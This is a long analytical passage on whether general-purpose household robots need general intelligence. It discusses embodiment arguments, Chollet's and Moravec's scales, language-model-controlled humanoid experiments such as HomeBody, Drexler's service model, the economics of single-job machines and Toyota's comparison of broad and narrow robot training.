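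Combining conditions also makes the forecast date later. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% chance that some system will build the car by the end of 2030, and a 50% chance that it will meet all the other conditions by then. If the two are independent, the chance of both is only 25%, so the forecaster's median for the whole question must be later than 2030. This is true even though the forecaster expects the car no later than the rest.

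A third possible cause is that nobody has much reason to try. A company that sells household robots earns nothing from teaching them to assemble a model Ferrari, and it has even less reason to make the same system pass a Turing test.

The gap between the two forecasts in the table shrank by about a year and a half. That might reflect progress in robotics in 2026, but it might equally reflect progress in conversation and programming. To isolate the effect of robots, Metaculus could ask the same forecasters the general question with and without the car requirement on the same day.

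A definition that leaves out physical work can still produce a late forecast. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and experienced forecasters about an AGI defined by non-physical tasks alone. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026) reports that the system had to outperform the top 10% of experts on 90% of those tasks, at no more than five times the human cost. The panel's median was 2050, about 17 years later than Metaculus's June forecast for a system that also builds the car. Different people made the two forecasts, but the level of performance a definition requires can evidently matter more than whether it includes physical work.

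### Four combinations of AGI and robot

The definitions differ in which combinations of AGI and robot they allow.

| Case | Example | Wording that rules it out |
|---|---|---|
| AGI without a capable body | Software that matches people at desk work but can't control a robot | *Physical AI*'s physical AGI; the model-car clause; Nilsson's test, if the system must do every job |
| AGI with a capable body | The same software connected to a good humanoid, which it may or may not control well | None of the definitions above |
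| General-purpose robot with AGI | A robot that does the chores and could also retrain as an accountant | None of the definitions above |
| General-purpose robot without AGI | A robot that does chores in any home but can't follow a novel | Definitions of the robot that require AGI or "any work"; using the coffee test as proof of AGI |

The model-car clause rules out an AGI that normally works without a body only if it can't control a robot. If it can, it could still qualify by using robot arms for the test.

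An AGI with a capable body is not necessarily a general-purpose robot. Under Hendrycks and colleagues' definition, a system could score 100% without ever having controlled a body, and then drop plates when connected to a humanoid robot. It might learn quickly, but the definition doesn't guarantee that. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026), a paper on how to judge claims about AGI, adds that the definition leaves unclear whether performing well when prompted is enough. It wouldn't be enough for a household robot, which also has to notice without a prompt that a pan is boiling over.

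For a robot maker, the last row matters most. A definition of AGI that requires robotic skill doesn't imply that a robot needs AGI. A robot that did every chore on Barnett's list and built the Ferrari but failed the Turing test would be general-purpose, though it would not be a general AI system under the Metaculus rules.

A demanding definition of a general-purpose robot can rule out building one without AGI. Sanctuary AI's robots would do any work a person can, including typing a legal brief, so they would also have to match people at cognitive work. The top grade on Long and colleagues' scale includes AGI among its technical requirements. Treating a physical test as proof of AGI also rules out a general-purpose robot without it. If making coffee in an unfamiliar kitchen were enough, a robot that could do nothing else would be an AGI.

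Barnett's standard avoids both problems. Its wording neither requires nor rules out AGI, so whether a robot could pass without AGI depends on how much reasoning the chores require.

### Does intelligence need a body?

Some researchers think the first case in the table, an AGI without a capable body, is impossible in practice, whatever the definition. In the 1980s, the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the influential claims that intelligence is situated in the world, not in theorems, and that intelligent behaviour develops from an agent's interaction with its environment (summarised in *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent, 2026). When Brooks later set out what an AGI should be able to do, he chose two agents "that do real work" and expected them to be as good as a person.

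The argument has some intuitive appeal. People rarely write down how hard to grip an egg or how a wet towel hangs, because everyone learns such things by handling eggs and towels. A system that had only read about them might lack this knowledge and so make mistakes even in conversation, such as when planning how to pack a picnic.

Brooks was the leading advocate of "reactive" robots, which link what they sense directly to what they do, without an internal model of the world. Lassiter and Bent point out that a purely reactive robot can act only in situations its designers considered in advance. Many researchers therefore favoured hybrids that also plan. This is evidence that interaction alone is not enough for intelligence, but a body could still be necessary.

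*Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) proposes a "Helen-Hawking model" of AGI, with human-level cognition but without human-level senses or dexterity. The name refers to Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed for much of his life. The paper accepts that an AGI has to interact with the world, but considers a screen, keyboard and mouse sufficient.

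Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking are weaker examples than they seem. Keller learned language through touch, when her teacher spelled words into her hand, and Hawking could move normally until early adulthood. Their lives show that a person can think brilliantly without sight and hearing, or after losing most movement, but not that a mind could develop without a body.

Recent AI models are better evidence for the reply. Generalist's GEN-1 learned about handling objects from recordings of people before it controlled a robot, so a model can learn from physical interaction that people carried out. The language model GPT-6 Astra, which outperformed trained robot policies on simulated tasks, evidently learned a good deal about the physical world without a body. But it succeeded in fewer than a quarter of attempts, so it may lack some of what people learn by handling objects.

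Morris and colleagues take a middle position. They leave physical tasks out of their definition, but concede that a system may need a body to acquire the knowledge for some cognitive tasks. The two views are compatible because a system could need a body to learn without having to pass a physical test. Burnell and colleagues likewise measure what a system can do, regardless of how it acquired the ability. If Brooks is right, systems without bodies will keep failing some of the cognitive tests, so researchers will be able to see the limitation without adding a robot task.

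Even then, AGI would need a body, but it wouldn't follow that a capable robot needs AGI. Brooks's own approach suggests it may not, since he built reactive robots to try to get useful behaviour without complex reasoning.

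## Whether open-ended physical work requires general intelligence

An owner could ask a household robot for almost anything, so many people assume that it would need AGI. Their reasoning, which they rarely spell out, has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A general-purpose robot has to carry out any reasonable request.
2. Reasonable requests can contain any kind of problem that people can solve.
3. So a general-purpose robot has to be able to solve any kind of problem that people can solve, which would make it an AGI.

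### Housework as an "AI-complete" problem

Computer scientists informally call a problem AI-complete if they think solving it would take AGI. Fanya Montalvo coined the term by analogy with the NP-complete problems of complexity theory. An efficient method for any one NP-complete problem would solve thousands of others, because programmers can rewrite the others as cases of it. If housework were AI-complete in this strict sense, people could rewrite any problem as a household request.

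A convincing example of physical work that requires general intelligence must be difficult because of the physical work itself. If a robot had to accept every request, its owner could ask it to prove a theorem and stick the proof on the fridge. But sticking a shopping list on the fridge would take the same physical skill, so the difficulty lies in the theorem.

The Next Web (2022) argued that a robot could change the same light bulb a million times, but would need AGI to change a bulb in any home or workplace. The job does vary a lot, since the bulb may be behind a glass shade, above a staircase or broken off in its socket. The article also said that robots were a long way from following an instruction to gather the dirty laundry. Three years later, a robot running π0.5, which is far from being an AGI, was putting laundry in a basket in homes it had never seen. The robot didn't have to search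 the whole house for the laundry, but the result suggests that a job can vary endlessly without requiring AGI.

### Dinner for an allergic guest

Cooking is a harder case because one request can contain several different problems. For example, an owner might ask the robot to make lasagne for a guest who is allergic to nuts, and the oven might turn out to be broken.

The robot has to know that some jars of pesto contain cashews, and that a chopping board may have traces of almond on it. It has to notice that the oven is cold, choose a dish it can cook on the hob with the same ingredients, and still serve dinner on time. It might also check whether a circuit breaker has tripped.

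A good language model can probably solve all of these problems in words. Chopping the onions and stirring the sauce without spilling it are harder for today's robots, so in this example the physical work is a bigger obstacle than the reasoning.

The request also involves fewer kinds of problem than the argument for AGI requires. The robot has to deal with food, health, electricity and timing, but it doesn't have to interpret a poem or audit a company. Asking it to repair the oven would make the request harder, because that might mean finding a fault on a circuit board, but most people would expect a hired cook to use the hob instead.

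A robot wouldn't have to solve every kind of problem to pass a test, even if every kind eventually turned up in some household. A housekeeper who can't follow a recipe in French is still a housekeeper. Barnett's standard allows a robot to fail at 5% of chores. If 2% of requests needed general intelligence, a robot could fail at all of those and still pass if it failed at no more than about 3% of the rest.

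The allergy does expose a weakness in this reply. A robot that serves the wrong sauce could kill the guest, but an average failure rate gives that mistake the same weight as a dropped sock. A robot that can't solve every problem therefore has to recognise the dangerous ones and stop.

### Letting the robot refuse or ask

A standard for general-purpose robots can limit the requests a robot must handle. It might cover cooking from a list of ingredients but exclude electrical repairs, and let the robot refuse a request or ask a question when it is unsure. The argument that the robot needs AGI then fails, because its first premise is that the robot must carry out every reasonable request.

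Recognising a problem is often much easier than solving it. A robot can detect that an oven is cold without understanding circuit boards. For allergies, it could follow a crude rule, such as refusing to cook for anyone with an allergy until the owner has approved the recipe and ingredients. The rule won't help if nobody mentions the allergy, but a human cook wouldn't know about it either.

The rule has to be good, but not perfect. Suppose the robot gets five requests a day, or 1,825 a year, and 2% of them, about 37, contain a problem it can't solve. If it recognises 90% of these, it will wrongly attempt about four a year. If it also asks an unnecessary question in 5% of ordinary requests, it will ask about 89 a year, or fewer than two a week. Most owners could put up with the questions, but whether they could put up with the four mistakes depends on how serious the mistakes are, so the robot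 should be most cautious around food, heat and medicine.

A standard that allows refusals must also limit them, or a robot that refused everything would never fail. The tester could report the share of requests the robot refused and its success rate on the rest. Questions that a human cook wouldn't need to ask, such as how to drain pasta, should count as requests for help.

Some definitions of a general-purpose robot, such as Sanctuary AI's, don't allow a limit on what people can ask it to do. The computer scientist Marvin Minsky also set no limit when he predicted in 1970 a machine that would "read Shakespeare, grease a car, play office politics", as Scientific American recounts. If a robot has a limited list of chores, people have to experiment to find out how much intelligence those chores take.

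### The same debate about driving

People had a similar debate about self-driving cars. In the LessWrong post *Is full self-driving an AGI-complete problem?*, kraemahz (2022) listed situations that might defeat a car that only follows rules, such as vandals throwing paint at its cameras, thieves posing as road workers to rob it, a sinkhole, or a landslide.

One commenter replied that people don't handle most of these situations well either. Another pointed out that a car only has to make the kinds of decisions people make in a few seconds, so it doesn't need most of what an AGI could do. The second reply works well for driving but less well for housework. Planning a dinner around an allergy takes longer than a few seconds, and a mistake may not become obvious until two hours later.

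According to CleanTechnica's *Elon Musk’s TED Talk* (2022), Elon Musk, whose company Tesla makes self-driving software, said that full self-driving requires solving "real-world AI" and vision, because people designed roads for eyes and brains. This is a weaker claim than the one sometimes attributed to him, that driving is AI-complete, because a system could be very good at seeing and predicting traffic but unable to write a contract.

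Brooks has argued that slow progress on driving was a reason to doubt that AGI was close, because a human-level AGI ought to be able to drive a car. He quoted Chris Urmson, who once led Google's self-driving project and expected driverless cars to spread over 30 to 50 years.

Waymo, which grew out of that project, now runs the leading robotaxi service, and its cars drive in cities without anyone at the wheel, though they are not AGIs. Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) quotes Waymo's Thirumalai as saying that better AI can't fully make up for poor sensors or missing maps. Waymo found that its cars saw far better with cameras, lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and radar together than with any of them removed. So the company solved part of the problem with equipment and preparation that a human driver doesn't need. A household robot could likewise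 use a detailed map of the kitchen or a sensor that detects a hot pan from across the room.

Driving is only a partial precedent for housework. A self-driving car does one job and mostly avoids contact with objects, while a household robot has to do many jobs and handle objects all day. Waymo also chooses the streets its cars drive on. The precedent is better evidence that people are bad at guessing which jobs need AGI than it is that housework can be done without AGI.

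### Chollet's levels of generalisation

A robot that copes with anything likely to happen in a house would fall between a robot that does one job and an AGI. The AI researcher François Chollet described such a middle level in 2019. He sorted systems by how different a new situation can be from what they and their builders have met before.

| Level | What the system can handle | Example |
|---|---|---|
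| Local generalisation | New cases of a task it already knows | Software that labels new photographs of cats |
| Broad generalisation | A wide family of tasks and places, including situations its makers could not foresee | A robot that passes the coffee test; a car that can drive anywhere |
| Extreme generalisation | Entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones | People, and possibly some other animals |

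The robot and the car are Chollet's own examples, but the photograph is not. He therefore places the coffee test a level below human intelligence, although others have proposed it as a test for AGI. On his scale, cooking a meal when the oven is broken needs broad generalisation, because the robot's makers may not have foreseen the fault but the job is still housework, whereas filling in the owner's tax return would be a different kind of task.

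The boundary between these levels is blurry. If the guest has an allergic reaction, calling an ambulance and finding her adrenaline pen could count as an unexpected part of serving dinner or as a new task. But the scale still describes a robot that is more adaptable than any specialised system and less general than a person.

Chollet also distinguishes skill from intelligence. He argues that with unlimited training data, developers can give a system any level of skill even if it generalises poorly. Robot companies already do some of this, as with Physical Intelligence's eight hours of sock recordings. If such recordings covered nearly everything that happens in homes, a robot might pass a test of chores with only local generalisation. Its owner would hardly notice this limitation until something happened that the recordings didn't cover.

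Long chores may need more than this. Qin and colleagues argue that trained robot policies can't by themselves consistently keep track of progress, change plans and recover from failures during long tasks. Many researchers now put a language model above the policy to do these things. This suggests that housework needs some broad reasoning, though much less than an AGI would have.

### Moravec's universal robots

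The roboticist Hans Moravec expected useful robots to arrive long before robots that could reason like people. In 2003 he described four generations of "universal robots" and compared each with an animal. He measured computing power in millions of instructions per second (MIPS).

| Generation | Animal | MIPS | Expected by about | What the robot could do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Lizard | 10,000 | 2020 | Almost any simple chore, given a program for it |
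| Second | Mouse | 300,000 | 2033 | Get better at a chore through rewards and punishments |
| Third | Monkey | 10 million | 2043 | Rehearse jobs in a simulation of its surroundings |
| Fourth | Human | 300 million | 2053 | Reason in the abstract |

Moravec based the scale on the retina, the layer of cells at the back of the eye. It detects edges and movement at about a million points, ten times a second. A computer needs at least a hundred instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes at least a billion instructions a second, or 1,000 MIPS. He then multiplied this by the ratio of the brain's weight to the retina's, a step he called risky.

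A first-generation robot would be general-purpose in a limited way. Its owner could load a program for mowing the lawn and later one for tidying, but the robot could handle only the problems each program covered, so it would probably stop at the broken oven. The second generation could learn to do a chore better, and the third could work out in advance that a pan was too full to carry. Even the third generation would fall short of human reasoning, so Moravec's scheme includes three kinds of useful robot that aren't AGIs.

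In his timetable, he misjudged what would hold robots back. A high-end gaming laptop can now do around 30 trillion simple calculations a second. If each counts as one instruction, that is 30 million MIPS, three times what he thought a monkeylike robot would need. He expected that by 2020 a robot with a small fraction of that power would be able to do almost any simple chore, but no robot can do that even now.

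Moravec was also wrong to predict that abstract reasoning would come last, since computers are now better at it than at washing dishes. This is surprising because he had himself observed in the 1980s that it is easier to make computers do well on intelligence tests than to give them the physical skills of a one-year-old, a pattern now known as Moravec's paradox. He presumably expected cheap computing to reverse it.

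### What animals show

Animals are the most familiar evidence that physical skill doesn't require human-level reasoning. A squirrel can cross trees it has never climbed, open nuts of different shapes and recover when a branch bends, but it can't understand a novel. Brooks drew a similar lesson from insects in the 1980s. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, he realised insects had little brainpower but were far more capable than his robots.

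The comparison with animals is limited because evolution had hundreds of millions of years to fit each animal to its own way of life, and few animals do jobs that somebody else has chosen. Assistance dogs can learn to open doors and fetch medicine, but even a short list of such tasks takes months of practice. Chimpanzees have hands much like ours, but that isn't enough to make them employable as cleaners.

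Chimpanzees would probably struggle with housework more because it depends on human conventions than because of their hands. These conventions include which food has gone off, which clothes can share a wash and which papers on the table are rubbish. An animal has no easy way to learn them, but the text used to train language models describes them many times. A robot might therefore combine an animal's physical adaptability with a language model trained on that text.

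It also isn't certain that animals lack general intelligence. Chollet leaves open whether some other species belong at his highest level. If a crow does, its skill with sticks isn't evidence that a robot can do open-ended physical work without general intelligence.

### HomeBody: a language model in charge of a humanoid

The reverse question is whether general intelligence would be enough for physical work. Nobody can yet test this with an undisputed AGI, but researchers can put one of the strongest general models in control of a robot and see what goes wrong. *HomeBody* (Huh, Gu and colleagues, September 2026) did this with GPT-6 Astra and a Unitree G1, a Chinese humanoid, in a kitchen new to the system.

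The robot first explores the room. Astra chooses where it goes, while cameras and lidar record what is there. Astra uses the recordings to build a digital copy of the kitchen in a simulator, so that it can reason about things the robot can't currently see. When a person gives an instruction, Astra chooses from a small library of skills, such as walking to a place, picking up an object, putting it down and opening a drawer. After each skill, Astra receives feedback on whether it worked and can try again or change its plan.

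In one task, Astra had the robot gather coffee bags on the kitchen island and throw away cartons of spoiled milk and orange juice. In another, a person said they had forgotten their medicine and asked the robot to get it and throw out a bad carton. The medicine was out of sight, so Astra used stored images to work out which drawer to open. The robot opened the drawer with its right hand, gave the person the medicine and later threw away the carton with its left hand.

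Astra had no training data from that kitchen, and Huh and colleagues trained no new policy for these tasks. HomeBody uses the library of skills where a conventional system would have a vision-language-action model between the language model and the robot's movements. HomeBody is good evidence that a general model can handle vague requests and unfamiliar rooms, two of the things people most often say would need AGI.

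The films don't show how often the robot succeeds, which would take repeated trials in many kitchens to establish. The robot is also slow. The clips of it walking, picking things up and putting them down play at 1.25 times normal speed, but the clip of it taking an object out of a drawer plays at 14 times and then four times normal speed. 凤凰网's *加州理工学院联合斯坦福推具身系统，让GPT-6 Astra帮人干活了* (2026) reports that the robot pauses between skills while Astra responds, doesn't rummage through things as people often do when tidying, and still has few skills. The skills run on a gaming laptop, and more complex ones may need a more powerful computer.

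The robot's skill library is the main limit. If the owner asked HomeBody to cook for the allergic guest, Astra could probably plan a safe dinner, but the robot has no skill for chopping an onion. A more intelligent model would have the same problem until somebody added the skill.

Researchers are looking for faster ways to add skills. *ATLAS* (2026) describes a system in which a G1 learns a skill from one video of a person and one instruction, with Claude Opus 5.5 directing the process. The robot has carried a box, picked up rubbish on its way to the sofa and written "Atlas" on a whiteboard. If the method also works for finer jobs such as chopping, a general model could add skills it lacked whenever it found a suitable video, and intelligence would then be enough in a looser sense.

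### Why better reasoning hasn't been enough

AI's recent record in mathematics shows that strong reasoning doesn't guarantee competence at household chores. In July 2025, models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, and AI has since proved results that mathematicians had been unable to prove for decades. Yet robots directed by AI still struggle to tidy a living room, and Figure's humanoid, which runs a trained policy, fails at 44% of its chores in unfamiliar homes.

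One likely reason is that mathematics is easier to practice than physical work. A model can attempt millions of mathematical problems, and a computer can check many of the answers within seconds. A robot learning to pour sauce has to practice either with real sauce, which someone has to clean up afterwards, or in a simulation, where the sauce behaves slightly differently.

*Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly what holds language models back. When models had to guide a simulated robot arm's every movement, the best of them completed 5.5% of kitchen tasks and several completed none. Thinking for longer made little difference for most models, but a simple tool for measuring distance helped much more. Claude Mythos Preview's success rate on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when it could move a marker over the camera image to learn how far away an object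 was.

The models were also 200 to 400 times too slow to keep a legged robot balanced in real time, which takes about 83 commands a second. They could give only one every 2.5 to 5 seconds. Even when Berman and colleagues paused the simulator between commands so that speed didn't matter, no model got the humanoid to stand up from the floor.

General reasoning helped when the work was new. On familiar tasks, a trained policy did better alone than with any language model supervising it, because the models overrode good movements. But on three new tasks that the policy always failed alone, supervision by the strongest models led to some successful attempts. This fits the idea that a robot needs little reasoning for routine work but more for unexpected problems.

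These models are older than GPT-6 Astra, and better tools have since fixed some of the weaknesses. In the July tests, every model failed to steer a real four-legged robot once around an office using only the robot's camera. In November, *EmbodiedBrain* (2026) described Astra directing a G1 to a bed, then to a fruit-and-vegetable area and back to the same bed after researchers switched off some of the lights. The system gave Astra a map and a lasting memory of places, and ordinary path-planning software kept the robot from bumping into things.

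Another way to test whether general intelligence is enough is to have a person control the robot, since people have it. Teleoperators can do many chores with today's robots, but even experienced ones failed about a fifth of the time when they folded shirts with unfamiliar robot arms. An AGI might improve with practice, as the operators would, but it would have to use the same clumsy grippers.

### Brooks on touch

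The best-known argument that today's humanoids will never be dexterous is based on their missing sense of touch. Learning from huge amounts of data has worked for speech recognition, image labelling and language. In *Why Today’s Humanoids Won’t Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks argues that in all three areas engineers already had good ways to record and store the signal, and prepared it carefully before the learning began. Telephone engineers, for instance, had spent decades finding out which parts of a voice a listener needs. Nobody has done the same for touch, so companies that train humanoids on videos of hands are leaving out much of what the hands sense.

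Brooks cites research that counted about 17,000 touch receptors in the hairless skin of a human hand, with around 1,000 at each fingertip. He also describes films from Roland Johansson's laboratory in Sweden, in which a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. When the researchers numb her fingertips, she fumbles and drops matches and takes four times as long.

The match experiment can also be read the other way, because the woman still lit the match, and she took four times as long as normal, which is within Barnett's limit of five. But she had far more sensory information and experience than a robot with two metal jaws and a camera. Only her fingertips were numb, so she could still feel the rest of her hand and the forces in her muscles, and she had a lifetime of practice with working fingertips.

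Robots have also done some of what Brooks expected to be very hard. He gave two of Holson's tasks as examples, cleaning peanut butter off the robot's own hand and hanging up a dress shirt with one sleeve inside out. Within about three months, Physical Intelligence's robot had cleaned off the peanut butter without any force sensors, though it had not hung up the shirt. According to Scientific American, Holson had thought home robots were 15 years away when he wrote his list of tasks. But Physical Intelligence's robot was unreliable, and a simple gripper is easier to clean than a hand with fingers, so Brooks could fairly reply that this isn't human dexterity.

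However, a household robot may not need human dexterity. Memo already folds clothes reliably, and folding depends much more on seeing the cloth than on feeling it. Brooks is arguing against companies that want humanoids to do any manual job a person can, including factory work as fiddly as lighting a match. A standard based on laundry, dishes and tidying requires much less dexterity. Brooks's company makes wheeled warehouse robots that compete with humanoids for investment, but that doesn't weaken his evidence about touch.

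Researchers have started to record touch as well. Brooks describes a device from Pulkit Agrawal's group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that holds a robot hand about ten centimetres from the wearer's own. The robot hand copies the wearer's finger movements, and its sensors record what it touches while the wearer feels some of the force through the joints. Brooks thinks the device is a step in the right direction but is far from capturing everything a person feels. If recordings like these turn out to be what robots lack, a developer could use them to train a much more dexterous robot without making it better at mathematics or conversation.

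## Whether a collection of specialised systems could meet the standard

An owner who wants clean dishes and folded shirts has little reason to care how many programs do the work. If each job on the list has a specialised system that can do it in the required places with few enough failures, then together the systems can do the whole list, even though none has general intelligence.

The best-known theory of this kind is Eric Drexler's Comprehensive AI Services (CAIS). *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019), written while he was a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, treats AI systems as providers of services, such as translation or engineering design, rather than as minds. No single service has to be general, but the collection can grow until it covers nearly everything people want done. The theory depends on AI research also being a set of tasks that AI can automate.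 The collection then includes a service that can develop new services to fill gaps.

In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler writes that "automated service development is general intelligence" and that "comprehensive" in CAIS plays the role of "general" in AGI, so he isn't arguing that general intelligence is unnecessary. By this reasoning, a kitchen robot could be quite narrow if software in a data centre could write any skill it lacked. Without such software, a collection of specialised systems can do only the tasks it already has skills for.

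*Myth* (2026), by the research group RethinkX, makes the bolder claim that machines can displace human labour without AGI, through "a collection of narrow but highly capable systems combined with a physical body". Employers need particular tasks done, and a robot doesn't have to reason about unrelated subjects to fold laundry. RethinkX cites AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and programs that play chess better than any person. These examples show that a narrow system can be superhuman, but they are weak evidence about housework, because a chess program always gets the same board and pieces.

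RethinkX adds that remote operators can supply the missing intelligence in the early years. That would help companies put robots to work sooner, but the operators' work counts as human help under a standard for general-purpose robots.

RethinkX also expects that by the 2040s machines will be able to do virtually everything a person can, better and more cheaply, whether or not anyone builds an AGI. But if those machines worked together as one system, it would match people at most cognitive tasks, which would make it an AGI under Morris and colleagues' definition. RethinkX avoids this conclusion partly by equating AGI with a "fully sapient", human-like mind, whereas most definitions depend only on what a system can do. So part of the disagreement is about whether to count the collection as one system.

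### What single-job robots already do

Specialised robots have a much better commercial record than versatile ones. The table uses figures from Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*.

| Machine | Job | Scale or price | Conditions it depends on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon's Vulcan | Picking and stowing varied goods | In use in Amazon warehouses | A zone without people; shelves within its short reach; a person for the rare item it can't handle |
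| Boston Dynamics' Stretch | Unloading boxes from containers | On sale, at an estimated $300,000–500,000 | An employee to bring it to the container |
| Robotaxis | Carrying passengers | Spreading across cities | A limited area; sometimes human monitoring |
| Mining trucks | Hauling ore | Thousands in use | Remote sites with little other traffic |

Amazon has over a million robotic units, but most have little autonomy, so the total is little evidence of how widely it uses Vulcan. The reliability estimate for such warehouse robots is also rough, ranging from just over 99% to 99.9%. At those rates, a robot that handles 5,000 items a day would fail on between five and almost 50 of them.

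A warehouse can combine such machines, for example by using Stretch to unload boxes, a mobile robot such as Amazon's Proteus to carry up to 400 kilograms across the floor, and Vulcan to put the goods away. People still have to open the boxes, but a manager can hire workers to fill such gaps or install conveyor belts to fill some of them. A family would find it harder to redesign its home to fill similar gaps.

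### A household with ten machines

Suppose the invented household with 20 hours of chores a week buys a separate machine for each of its ten chores. Each costs $2,000 and lasts five years, so the set costs as much as one NEO. If the machines work perfectly, they cost this much for each hour of work they save:

| Machines | Price | Hours saved in five years | Cost per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| For the five longest chores | $10,000 | 4,680 | $2.14 |
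| For the five shortest chores | $10,000 | 520 | $19.23 |
| All ten | $20,000 | 5,200 | $3.85 |

The family would probably buy the first five machines and water the plants themselves. So a bundle can be good value without covering many kinds of chore.

A price of $2,000 is too low for most of these machines, though. An automatic cat feeder is cheap because it needs no hands. But a machine that takes out the rubbish has to find the bin, lift out the bag, tie it and get through the door. It needs cameras, a mobile base and probably two arms, since the one-armed robot from Loki Robotics can't close a bag. With the right software, the same hardware could also bring in the post. At least seven of the ten chores need hands. If a separate machine did each of those seven chores and cost as much as Isaac 1, the total would be about $56,000.

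Putting many specialised programs in one body would be much cheaper, and RethinkX also describes its collection of narrow systems as sharing one body. For a household robot, the relevant comparison is therefore between separate skills and a single general model on the same hardware.

Ten machines do have a large advantage over one because they can work at the same time. A single robot that takes five times as long as a person needs 100 hours for the week's chores. With ten equally slow machines, the busiest, which does the cooking, needs only 30 hours. The other nine can also keep working if one breaks down.

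But some jobs involve several machines. For laundry, one machine might collect the clothes, another wash them, a third fold them and a fourth put them away. If each machine succeeds 99% of the time and each of the three handovers succeeds 95% of the time, the whole job succeeds 0.99⁴ × 0.95³, or about 82%, of the time. With perfect handovers, it would succeed 96% of the time. The owner could do the handovers, but at two minutes each, five loads a week would take half an hour, a sixth of the time the family spends on laundry.

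Wet shirts can also sit in the drum while every machine does its own job correctly, because no machine has the job of moving them. RethinkX acknowledges in its work on humanoids that most jobs entail "responsibility for a range of tasks". A housekeeper is responsible for the laundry as a whole, so she would notice the shirts.

Nobody has built a machine for some household tasks, such as rehanging a fallen curtain or getting an earring out from behind a radiator. If these take 15 minutes a week, they add only about 1% to the household's chore time, so they would hardly affect a score based on hours. The ten machines would score much lower under a standard that draws jobs from a list of 1,000 activities. If they could do 50 of the activities between them, they would score 5%.

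A company could cover such a list with one robot body by training a separate skill for each entry. At eight hours of recordings per skill, about what Physical Intelligence used for the sock, 1,000 skills would take 8,000 hours, or four weeks' work for 50 people. Even if all the skills worked reliably, the robot couldn't rehang the curtain unless somebody had thought to include that task.

### Whether the part that chooses must be general

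A robot with many separate skills needs something to decide which skills to use, in what order, and what to do when one fails. Developers increasingly use general language models for this. Figure has connected its robots to OpenAI's models, and Elon Musk has said his company's Grok model will coordinate Tesla's Optimus robots. In HomeBody, GPT-6 Astra chooses from a small skill library.

There is a good argument that the chooser has to be general. An owner who says "get the house ready for my mother" hasn't named any skill. The chooser has to plan for clean sheets because a guest is coming, make sure they are dry before they go on the bed, and count a pillow left on the floor as a failure. If it can do this for any request, the system still has general intelligence, but in the chooser rather than in the skills. Drexler's theory is compatible with this, since he expected broadly capable systems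 to coordinate narrower ones.

The opposite answer is that a limited list of services needs only a limited system to choose from it. For example, ten buttons and a timetable could run ten machines. Drexler proposed something more flexible, in which software represents every request and service as a list of numbers, with similar meanings getting similar numbers, and picks the service closest to the request. "Mop the hall" would select floor cleaning even if nobody had programmed that phrase. If no service was close enough, the robot could refuse. A fairly small model can do this kind of matching, but it can go wrong when similar requests need different treatment. "Wash the wool jumper" is close to "wash the clothes", so the robot may wash the jumper like other clothes and shrink it.

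A very capable chooser can also interfere too much. In Anthropic's robotics tests, language models that could overrule a trained policy made it worse at tasks it could already do. The best recent models preserve most of the policy's performance because they are better at recognising when a movement will fail. For routine chores, the chooser should therefore start the right skill and let it run without intervening.

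The component that chooses among the robot's skills has to be about as broad as the requests it receives. If owners may ask for anything, the chooser probably needs general intelligence. If the standard covers only housework and lets the robot refuse requests or ask questions, the chooser needs broad knowledge of language and homes, but not of unrelated subjects such as contract law. HomeBody shows that a very general model is good enough to choose among skills, but it doesn't show that a less general one would fail. A tester could find out by replacing the chooser with smaller and smaller models and seeing when the robot's success rate starts to fall.

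### Toyota's comparison of broad and narrow training

Developers also have to decide whether to train each skill from scratch or start them all from a broadly trained model. The most careful comparison is the Toyota Research Institute's *A Careful Examination of Large Behavior Models for Multitask Dexterous Manipulation* (TRI LBM Team, 2025).

The team trained a model on about 1,700 hours of demonstrations. About 545 of those hours came from the institute and covered 532 tasks, and the rest came mostly from public robot data. The team then fine-tuned a copy of the model for each test task and compared it with a policy of the same design trained only on demonstrations of that task.

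Each policy attempted each real task 50 times and each simulated task about 200 times in each set of conditions, for a total of 1,800 real attempts and over 47,000 simulated ones. In the real trials, two robot arms did tabletop tasks ranging from putting a kiwi in the middle of the table to coring and slicing an apple. The people running the trials didn't know which policy was in control. They ran the policies in random order and used a camera overlay to put the objects back in the same places for each one.

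The table counts the tasks on which one policy's success rate was higher by a statistically significant margin. "New" tasks were not part of the broad training, though both policies got demonstrations of them.

| Test | Tasks | Fine-tuned broad model better | No clear difference | Single-task policy better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar tasks, simulated | 16 | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| The same tasks with changed lighting, colours and camera positions | 16 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
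| Familiar tasks, real | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| New long tasks, simulated | 5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| New long tasks, real | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |

On most familiar tasks in familiar conditions, there was no clear difference between the single-task policies and the fine-tuned model. The single-task policy was clearly better at turning a cup upside down, where the fine-tuned model succeeded only 33.5% of the time. In 89 of the fine-tuned model's 200 attempts, the robot never moved from its starting position. With changed lighting and colours, the single-task policy did better at stacking plates instead. With 50 real attempts per policy, a gap of 15 percentage points could easily go undetected, so two policies with no clear difference were not necessarily equally good.

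The broad model had its largest advantages when conditions changed or demonstrations were scarce. It made more progress in setting a breakfast table after fine-tuning on 15% of the demonstrations than the single-task policy did after training on all of them. The team estimates that broad training cuts the data needed for a new task by a factor of three to five.

Without fine-tuning, the broad model had no such advantage. In eight comparisons on real robots, it did worse than the single-task policies in three and showed no clear difference in the other five. The team suspects that the model's small language component sometimes failed to steer it to the right task. After the trials, the team also found a scaling error in the training data, which probably made the broad model perform slightly worse when conditions changed.

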